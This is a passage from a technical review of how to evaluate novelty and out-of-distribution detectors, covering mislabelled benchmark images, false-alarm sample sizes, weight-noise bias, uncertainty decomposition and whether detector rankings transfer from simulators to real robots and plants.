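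Image benchmarks have had a similar problem. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of 12 collections that researchers had used as OOD data for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Leaving out unclear images, they found an object from one of the 1,000 classes in 59.5% of the images from one collection and 57.0% from another. The lowest share was 2.5%. A strong classifier often confidently recognised such an object in the background, which the benchmark counted as a mistake. When a weaker classifier missed the object and was unsure, the benchmark counted this as correctly detecting an OOD image. In a comparison of two detectors on four collections, removing the mislabelled images improved the stronger detector's score more each time.

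### Checking novelty without the monitor

The novelty check should use information the monitor doesn't have. The simulator's log contains the car's exact offset, angle and speed, while the monitor receives only camera frames. The engineer can measure how far each takeover state is from the nearest state in the training laps, and do the same for the states in a separate set of clean laps. A takeover state counts as unfamiliar if its distance is greater than 99% of the clean-lap distances. For fog, the log records the visibility, but someone still has to judge whether light fog changes the picture noticeably.

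People who make such judgements should not see the monitor's scores. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) describe a careful procedure for photographs in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They started with 2,597 ImageNet images that an earlier project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Two trained annotators labelled each image independently, using a reverse image search, a language model's description and examples of the most similar classes. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed.

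The earlier project had marked 474 of these images as definitely outside the 1,000 classes. The new annotators confirmed only 205 of them (43%), found a valid ImageNet object in 197 (42%) and could not decide on the other 72. These were the difficult cases left over from 50,000 images, so the error rate would be lower for ordinary images. But an engineer testing a monitor on borderline cases will have a similar problem, and should report how many were too ambiguous to use.

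Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that a detector good enough to clean a difficult test set would already have solved the problem that the set is meant to pose. They therefore checked all 5,879 images in their own benchmark by eye, using a classifier's top five predictions only as a reminder of which classes to look for.

Using the monitor under test as the filter would be worse still, because discarding low-scoring noisy-copy rollouts as "not really OOD" raises the AUROC whether or not the monitor is any good. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) do the opposite in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, searching a generative model's outputs for the plausible outliers that a detector most confidently accepts as familiar. Like other searches for failures, this finds weaknesses but doesn't show how common they are.

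### How many clean runs are enough?

If the true false-alarm rate per run is $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

If a detector raises no false alarms in 300 clean runs, the upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 1%. With one false alarm, the limit rises to about 1.6%. If each run is a two-minute lap, a 1% rate means one false alarm every 3 hours and 20 minutes of driving, which drivers might find annoying. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs without an alarm.

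A small set of clean runs also makes the threshold unreliable. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a good example of current practice, sums the scores across each rollout's time steps and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of these totals, using 50 clean rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for the real one. With 10 rollouts, even a threshold at the highest clean score gives an expected false-alarm rate of 9%, and there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above 26%. Such small numbers are understandable because real robot runs are expensive, but they make the intended 5% false-alarm rate only a rough target.

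Counting frames instead of runs doesn't solve the problem. The 300 clean laps contain 720,000 frames at 20 frames a second, and the formula would give a limit of about 0.0004% per frame if they were independent. But frames from the same lap share the same light, speed and starting position, and one odd shadow can raise the score for several seconds. If each of $n$ runs has $m$ frames, and the scores of two frames from the same run have an average correlation of $\rho$, the average score is only as precise as it would be with

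$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. For $\rho=0.2$, the 720,000 frames are worth about 1,500, or five per lap. Recording more frames per second would hardly help.

To calculate a confidence interval for the AUROC, the engineer should resample whole rollouts with replacement, not single frames. If each noisy copy drives several laps, the engineer should resample whole copies, because laps by the same copy mostly repeat the same mistakes. Even 300 independent runs support claims only about the tracks, weather and traffic they came from.

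### Does weight noise favour detectors that use weight noise?

Some detectors add noise to a model's weights. Singh and Mishra's, for instance, measures disagreement among the noisy copies. Testing such a detector on data generated by other noisy copies could be circular.

Granz, Heurich and Landgraf (2024), in *WeiPer*, use weight noise in a different way. An image classifier's last layer has one weight vector $w$ for each class, which it multiplies by the image's features. WeiPer makes many noisy versions of each vector:

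$$\tilde w=w+\delta\,\|w\|\,\frac{\eta}{\|\eta\|},$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise and $\delta$ sets its relative length. In a space with many dimensions, the noise is nearly at right angles to $w$, so $\delta=1$ turns the vector by about 45 degrees. The simplest WeiPer score is the highest class probability, averaged over all the noisy versions of the layer, and a low average means the image is probably OOD. A fuller version also compares the distribution of the image's feature values, before and after the noisy layer, with the average for the training data. WeiPer beat the competing methods on two of eight benchmarks and did consistently well on OOD images that resembled the training images.

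WeiPer averages confidence and does not measure disagreement directly, but its score still depends partly on how sensitive a prediction is to the model's weights. If an image gets a confident label only with the exact trained weights, adding noise to those weights will lower the confidence and make the image look unfamiliar.

Test cases from noisy driving copies could favour detectors that measure how sensitive the output is to the weights. When the noise is small, a copy's steering differs most from the original's where this sensitivity is highest. Suppose it is highest at one sharp bend, even though the bend appeared in every training lap. Noisy copies will often go off course there, so many of the test cases will come from that bend. The detector will also give high scores there, even on clean frames, so it would appear to detect unfamiliar positions when it is only responding to the bend.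 Comparing each case with clean frames from the same part of the track would remove much of this advantage.

This bias is a risk, but nobody seems to have shown that it occurs or how large it is. It doesn't undermine WeiPer's published results, which come from standard image collections not made with weight noise.

An experiment could measure the bias by crossing two detectors with two generators. One detector would use weight noise, and the other, such as an autoencoder, would not. The generators would be noisy copies and random steering. The engineer would match the two sets of rollouts for how far the car was from familiar positions and how often the original network then failed, but not for the place on the track. If $A_{wn}$ is the AUROC of the weight-noise detector on noisy copies, $A_{wr}$ its AUROC on random steering, and $A_{an}$ and $A_{ar}$ are the autoencoder's, the extra advantage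 is

$$B=(A_{wn}-A_{wr})-(A_{an}-A_{ar}).$$

If the four values are 0.90, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.82, then $B$ is 0.08. Both detectors scored higher on the noisy copies, but the weight-noise detector gained 0.08 more. The engineer could then repeat the test with noisy copies of a second network with the same design and training data but different starting weights. If $B$ disappears, the advantage came from sharing one network's weights, whereas if it stays, both networks are probably sensitive in the same places. To include WeiPer, the steering network would have to be a classifier that chooses among a fixed set of angles.

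### Which kind of uncertainty should rise?

A novelty monitor should respond to epistemic uncertainty, but many tests only show that some kind of uncertainty rose. In *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery*, Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024) tried to test epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately, using sensor recordings from a motor's bearings. They cut the recordings, which covered healthy bearings and five kinds of fault, into 15,744 segments of 512 measurements and trained networks to identify the condition.

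The epistemic test used each of the six conditions in turn as the OOD data, leaving it out of the training data. The aleatoric test added one of four types of noise to 20% of the validation and test bursts. The noise had about three times the power of the signal at the strong setting, the same power at the medium setting, and about a third of the power at the slight setting.

They compared dropout, a Bayesian network (which has a probability distribution for some of its weights) and two ensembles of four networks. The table gives the share of bursts that each method flagged, using a threshold set on familiar validation data alone. The noise results are averages over the four types.

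| Method | Unseen condition | Familiar, same test | Strong noise | Medium noise | Slight noise | No added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 71% | 9% | 74% | 47% | 26% | 10% |
| Bayesian network | 70% | 15% | 79% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Ensemble, one design | 94% | 15% | 89% | 76% | 56% | 19% |
| Ensemble, two designs | 97% | 10% | 94% | 80% | 54% | 10% |

The ensemble with two designs did best overall. With a second threshold, its false alarms in the first test fell from 10% to 2%, and it still caught 89% of the unseen conditions. But Jalayer and colleagues chose that threshold using validation examples of the same unseen condition, which an engineer trying to detect an unknown fault wouldn't have.

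The false-alarm rates may also be too low. Each burst starts 200 measurements after the previous one, so neighbouring bursts share 61% of their data. The researchers divided the bursts at random and used 70% for training. About 91% of the familiar test bursts would therefore have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, and would resemble the training data more closely than a new recording would.

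The division into epistemic and aleatoric tests is only partly convincing. Leaving a condition out of the training data does create epistemic uncertainty, since examples of that condition would reduce it. But the networks had not trained on the added noise either. Training on it would probably remove some of the uncertainty it caused, and that part is epistemic too. "Unseen condition" and "unseen noise" would be more accurate names for the two tests.

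The score also cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In both tests, it is the entropy $H$ of the average prediction $\bar p$, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the conditions. For $K$ networks with predictions $p_k$, this entropy has two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_k\,\|\,\bar p).$$

The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, a common estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The second part is their disagreement, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. If two networks both give each of two faults a 50% probability, the total is 0.69 and the disagreement is zero. If each network is certain of a different fault, the total is still 0.69, but all of it is disagreement. The researchers could have calculated both parts from the predictions they already had.

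The lane-keeping test can include a similar check if the networks predict probabilities for several steering angles. At a familiar fork, each network should give substantial probability to steering either way, and the predictions should be similar across networks. In fog that was absent from the training data, the predictions should differ more between networks. If a monitor raises an alarm at the fork, it is responding to ambiguity, so high scores in the fog would be weak evidence that it can recognise unfamiliar scenes.

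## Do results on generated data predict performance on real surprises?

Suppose the lane-keeping monitor detects nearly all the fog, random steering and low tyre grip in the simulator. The engineer would like to conclude that it will also detect whatever goes wrong on a real road, but that depends on an assumption about how the generated cases relate to the real ones.

### What the inference assumes

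Unfamiliar cases come in types, such as sudden jolts and slow drifts. Let type $k$ make up a share $g_k$ of the generated cases and $r_k$ of the real ones. The monitor catches a share $d_k$ of the generated cases of that type and $d'_k$ of the real ones. The overall detection rates then differ by

$$D_{\text{real}}-D_{\text{gen}}=\sum_k(r_k-g_k)\,d_k+\sum_k r_k\,(d'_k-d_k).$$

The first sum comes from the difference in the mix of types between generated and real cases. The second comes from generated cases that are easier or harder to detect than real cases of the same type. The engineer has to assume that both sums are small or that they happen to cancel.

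For example, suppose the monitor catches 98% of jolts and 30% of drifts, both in the simulator and on the road. It catches 91% of the generated cases if 90% of them are jolts, but only 44% of the real cases if 80% of them are drifts.

To choose the better of two monitors, only their ranking has to carry over from the simulator to the road, but that can change too. A rival that catches 80% of jolts and 60% of drifts would score 78% in the simulator and 64% on the road, so choosing by simulator score would pick the wrong monitor.

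Generated cases can mislead in three ways:

| Problem | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Too easy | Static in place of a camera frame | Try a very simple detector on the same cases |
| Physically impossible | Two solid objects that overlap | Compare the log with physical limits |
| Possible, but unlike what occurs | Only jolts, when most real faults are drifts | Compare the cases with incident records |

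*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a physically impossible event in a simulated task with a tube and a rack. The tube sank about 13 mm into the top of the rack, and the physics engine then ejected it at 2.6 metres per second. A detector that flags this has found an error in the simulator. Removing such errors may not make a simulator realistic, though. In 2,880 simulated runs of eight robot policies, the errors were rare in successful runs and did not explain the gap between simulated and real results. Mutants of neural networks are possible, but they often fail on different inputs from networks with real faults.

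### DEEDEE: two statistics against complex detectors

A detector can do well on the standard reinforcement-learning tests with very little information. The one in *DEEDEE*, from October 2025, calculates two statistics for each sensor over the last ten time steps. One is the average reading. The other measures how close the latest reading, $x_{10}$, is to the nine before it:

$$k=1.5\,\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2\Big).$$

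Like DEXTER, DEEDEE scores these values with random splits of the data, but DEXTER calculates 794 statistics per sensor. DEEDEE took about 2 seconds to train, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the published results for each group of tests.

| Tests | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-correlated noise in readings (12) | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
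| Time-correlated noise in the state (12) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Minor faults, two robot arms (10) | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Severe faults, pushing arm (5) | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Severe faults, reaching arm (5) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The researchers claim that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests with noisy readings, but their results show PEDM ahead in one of them, 0.87 to 0.82. They also tuned $\sigma$ on 100 extra episodes, which would have helped DEEDEE if those episodes contained the same kinds of noise as the tests.

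They don't explain why two statistics that don't measure autocorrelation can detect a change in it. A possible reason is that both change a lot when the noise becomes smoother. If the noise is independent with standard deviation $s$, the average of ten values has a standard deviation of $0.32s$. If the noise is equally strong but autocorrelated with $\phi=0.95$, the average's standard deviation rises to $0.92s$, and the expected sum of squares in the formula falls from $18s^2$ to about $4s^2$.

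These results may mean that real anomalies also leave simple traces. A misaligned sensor shifts an average, and a loose part makes the readings rougher. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) gives some support for this from industry. It describes work by Kravchik and Shabtai, who detected a high share of the attacks in three public data sets from industrial control systems. They used suitable preprocessing and principal component analysis, a linear method that process engineers have used for decades.

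The other reading is that the benchmarks are easy, or that a detector can score well on them without detecting the fault. The robot-arm results support this reading. DEEDEE never scored higher on the severe fault in any of the ten pairs of minor and severe faults, even though the minor faults change a quantity by only about 1%. Like DEXTER, it may be responding to the stage of the episode and not to the fault, and matched-time scoring would show whether it is.

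The noise results are more convincing, because the calculation shows how DEEDEE could respond to the noise itself. It is not yet known how often real faults leave the same trace as this noise. If a two-statistic detector performs as well as a complex one on a generated test, that test gives no reason to prefer the complex one.

### Extrapolation, changed physics and random inputs

In *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on three levels of shift. Their neural network replaces a compute-intensive molecular simulation of a flowing fluid. An autoencoder compresses the velocities in a small box of fluid, and a recurrent network predicts the next step. The training data came from where vortices form in the wake behind a cylinder.

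The mildest shift used boxes further away in the same flow, where the vortices were dying out. The next used Couette flow, in which the velocity of fluid between two plates is steady and changes linearly from one plate to the other. The researchers call this a shift in physics, though the molecules obey the same laws and only the surroundings differ. The most extreme shift used random numbers in a normal range, which don't correspond to any possible flow.

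Besides dropout and an ensemble of six networks, they tested three other methods. A Gaussian process assigns higher uncertainty to inputs further from the training data. Evidential deep learning trains the network to output an uncertainty along with its prediction. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the trained weights, using the curvature of the loss. The table gives AUROCs only for the autoencoder.

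| Method | Extrapolation | Couette flow | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ensemble | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
| Laplace | 0.485 | 0.004 | 0.683 |

The ranking hardly changed between levels. The Gaussian process and the ensemble were always at the top, tying on the two larger shifts, and the evidential method was always third. Dropout was fourth on the two physical flows, but Laplace overtook it on random inputs. The rank correlation between the results for random inputs and for extrapolation is about 0.87, but five methods are too few to support a firm conclusion.

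The scores themselves did not carry over reliably. Laplace did better than chance on random inputs, but on Couette flow it scored 0.004 because it almost always gave the unfamiliar flow lower uncertainty than the familiar one. The two-sided reporting that Nasvytis and colleagues used would turn that score into 0.996, an excellent result.

When the researchers tested the full model with its recurrent network, the ensemble also scored lower on extrapolation (0.541) and Couette flow (0.574) than on random inputs (0.720). The researchers suspect a mismatch, because they had trained all the recurrent networks with the same autoencoder and then paired them with different ones. The Gaussian process scored 1.000 at every level, and the evidential method scored at least 0.964.

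The Gaussian process had an unfair advantage because Ebert and colleagues chose its settings to separate these OOD data sets from the familiar data. They also note that it may flag flows that the network predicts well. Couette flow is simple, so a high score there may correctly signal that the flow is unfamiliar without meaning that the network will predict it badly.

### Generated and real photographs

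Researchers usually test an OOD detector for images on a substitute OOD data set, such as photographs of house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023) object in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the choice is fairly arbitrary and doesn't guarantee anything about performance in real use. Some popular pairs of data sets had also become too easy. On one pair that included house numbers, a leading detector already had an AUROC above 0.995.

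One method generated harder images from the training data alone. It rewarded a generator for images that looked similar to the training photographs but made an ensemble of classifiers disagree about the label. The generated images contain patches of familiar objects in a strange order, so they show nothing recognisable.

The ImageNet experiments compared five or six detectors on each of six classifiers, using the generated images and four collections of real photographs. For every classifier, the detectors ranked in the same order on all five image sets, but their AUROCs varied. For one classifier, the best detector scored 0.88 on the generated images and between 0.76 and 0.98 on the real collections.

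This is good evidence that impossible images can be used to rank detectors correctly, but it has limits. Nearly all the detectors differed only slightly in how they used the classifier's outputs. An ensemble always ranked first, and the test may have favored ensembles because ensemble disagreement had guided the generator, although ensembles also ranked first on the real photographs. The real collections are also substitutes for the surprises met in real use, and Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that they assume such collections indicate performance there.

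Agreement across five image collections may also be unusual. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) compared seven algorithms on 690 data sets and found the rankings highly unstable. The rankings depended most on the choice of data sets and the algorithms' settings. They recommend using at least 200 data sets, far more than any simulator study described here used.

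Generated anomalies seem to predict how detectors will rank on real anomalies better when both are of the same kind. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) used artificial images to choose among detectors. Testing on images from a diffusion model ranked the detectors well when the normal images showed one species of bird or flower and the anomalies were other species. When the anomalies were only the most similar species, the rankings were good for flowers but not for birds. Pasting a patch into a normal image imitated small local defects better than the diffusion model did.

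*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) similarly found that synthetic images helped to compare how robust networks that label every pixel in an image were to real changes in conditions, especially large ones. When unfamiliar objects were inserted into images, the most realistic insertions gave the best estimates of real performance. Image quality mattered less for training, where even unchecked images improved the networks.

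### Impossible inputs as stress tests

There is still a good case for random and impossible inputs, because they are easy to generate and clearly OOD, whereas fog or an off-centre car may turn out to be within the training distribution. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that an OOD image does not need to show a real object if it has the property under test.

Failing such a test is also more informative than passing it. Dropout scored only 0.649 on random numbers in the fluid study, so an engineer could reject that configuration before running a harder test, whereas a perfect score would only have justified further testing.

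A monitor can receive sensor data that no road or chemical process could produce. A loose cable can fill a camera frame with static, and an attacker can replay old readings while the plant does something else. The monitor should catch these inputs too. As with different severities, the engineer should report results on them separately from results on plausible cases.

### Goodhart's law and the "wrong questions"

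Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found an example in a benchmark where a model answers questions about images. Its designers had arranged the data so that common answers to a kind of question in training were rare in the test, for example by making "no" the usual answer where "yes" had been.

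The researchers exploited this with a program that did not use the images and answered at random, favouring answers that had been rare in training. It got 83% of yes/no questions and 49% of number questions right, while the best published methods in their comparison got 73% and 31%. They found that most published methods relied on the known reversal in some way, and that many researchers had also used the test set to choose their models' settings.

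The best reply is that the researchers misused the test and a better procedure would have exposed the trick. The random program got almost none of the other questions right. On yes/no questions from the training distribution, its accuracy was only 55%, compared with 79% for an ordinary trained model. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend also testing the same model on familiar data, and using several kinds and levels of shift. Keeping one generator back until the end also helps. These precautions make a test harder to exploit without making its cases more realistic.

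Li and colleagues object that a classifier may never learn what sets an unfamiliar object apart. This objection is more fundamental because it applies even if everybody uses the test honestly. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it with dogs. A detector that measured distance in the network's features had an AUROC of 0.537, because the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'.

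One argument against ensembles is that unlimited familiar data would remove uncertainty about the model's weights, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In one experiment, giving a small Bayesian classifier more familiar data made it worse at detecting OOD images.

The answer may depend on the model. If the model is a straight line, enough data between 0 and 1 fixes its value everywhere. Flexible curves can fit the same data perfectly and still take many different values at 5, so the flexible models in an ensemble can keep disagreeing there, though they aren't guaranteed to.

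The strongest reply is that a monitor can be useful without answering the exact question of whether an input is OOD. For instance, PEDM detects changed dynamics from its prediction errors, not from a classifier's features. Engineers can also test whether a detector works for the shifts they expect. Neither point shows that a detector will work for shifts they have not tested.

A detector tuned to known cases can fail on new ones, as a simple example from Li and colleagues shows. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the OOD values follow the same curve centred on 2. A detector that scores each value by its distance from 0 has an AUROC of 0.86. One that gives higher values higher scores has an AUROC of 0.92, so it would do better in a test on these cases. If the next OOD values are centred on −2 instead, the distance detector's AUROC is still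 0.86, but the other detector's falls to 0.08.

### The same detectors on simulated and real systems

The best agreement between simulated and real results comes from detectors that judge whether a robot completed its task. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on recordings of 2,197 attempts from 12 real and two simulated sources. Ranked by average balanced accuracy, the models came out in nearly the same order on the real and simulated recordings (rank correlation 0.95). The scores were also close, at 0.76 and 0.77 for the best model.

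This agreement is partly due to the wide range of quality among the models, several of which did little better than guessing on both. The simulated failures also arose naturally while robot policies attempted their tasks. Navasardyan and colleagues warn that deliberately constructed failures, such as edited recordings, can leave traces that a detector learns to recognise. Their results are about detecting failure after an attempt has ended, so they don't show how well a novelty monitor would transfer.

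Blakely's study addresses the question more directly. He tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. He added the same kinds of disturbance to both, such as sensor drift, replayed readings and oscillating flows, and scaled each to the instrument's normal range. At the severity he emphasises, the readings were often unusual but stayed within their permitted limits, so a simple limit alarm would not go off.

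With thresholds set for a 0.1% false-positive rate, the classical methods caught every case of six of the seven disturbances on the simulator. Neural methods caught at least 89% of cases for two disturbances. On the real recordings, detection rates fell by amounts that varied with the detector and the disturbance, and the neural methods did worst.

The rankings were more consistent. When the detectors were ranked by area under the curve, the Spearman rank correlation between the two processes was 0.745, and Kendall's was 0.564. Kendall's measure is the number of pairs of detectors in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Eleven detectors make 55 pairs, so if there were no ties, 43 pairs kept their order and 12 reversed. An engineer who picked the better of two detectors on the simulator would therefore have picked the worse one for the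 plant about one time in five.

The disturbances were artificial in both the simulated and the real data, because Blakely added them to the real data by editing recordings of normal operation. The study therefore tests whether results carry over to real background data, not to real surprises. The simulated and real processes also differed, so some of the change in results may not be due to simulation.

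Blakely also describes a larger comparison by Hartung and colleagues, who tested 30 methods on a simulated chemical plant and two real pilot plants, using each process's own faults. Average scores on the real data were far below those usually published for the simulator. No method was consistently best, and the ranking depended on the measure and the process. These results are less encouraging than Blakely's and probably more relevant to ordinary faults.

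Driving failures found in simulation can be mostly real even when the simulation misses many others. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) compared the effects of disturbances on a simulated and a physical rover. About 95% of the disturbances that caused failure in simulation also did so on the real rover. However, the F1 score of 0.79 implies that only about 67% of the disturbances that caused failure on the real rover also did so in simulation. The times to failure had a correlation of 0.617. These results support using a simulator to find dangerous disturbances, but not to conclude that the rest are safe.

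### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests the same novelty detectors on both generated cases and unplanned incidents in the same system. To do so, researchers would build a simulator of one real machine, fix every detector's settings and threshold, and rank the detectors separately for each generator. They would then run all the detectors silently on the real machine and record what happened.

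*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) judges a simulator by success rates and by whether it preserves the ranking of robot policies and the pattern of failures under each kind of change. Detectors could be compared in the same way, which would show, for instance, whether a simulator predicts their real performance in fog but not after a steering fault.

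The experiment would need more than a few detectors, because two unrelated rankings of only four agree perfectly one time in 24. *H2RBench* (2026), which compares four methods for training robots, pools its results across tasks because rankings within a single task are unstable. It also counts a reversed pair more heavily when the real difference between the two methods is large.

The main limit would be the number of real incidents. With 30 independent incidents, a measured detection rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Researchers could add staged faults, such as a loosened sensor, but they would have to report those separately because somebody chose them. They would also need to search periods with no recorded incidents for any that nobody noticed. Records drawn only from crashes and existing alarms would favour detectors that resemble those alarms.
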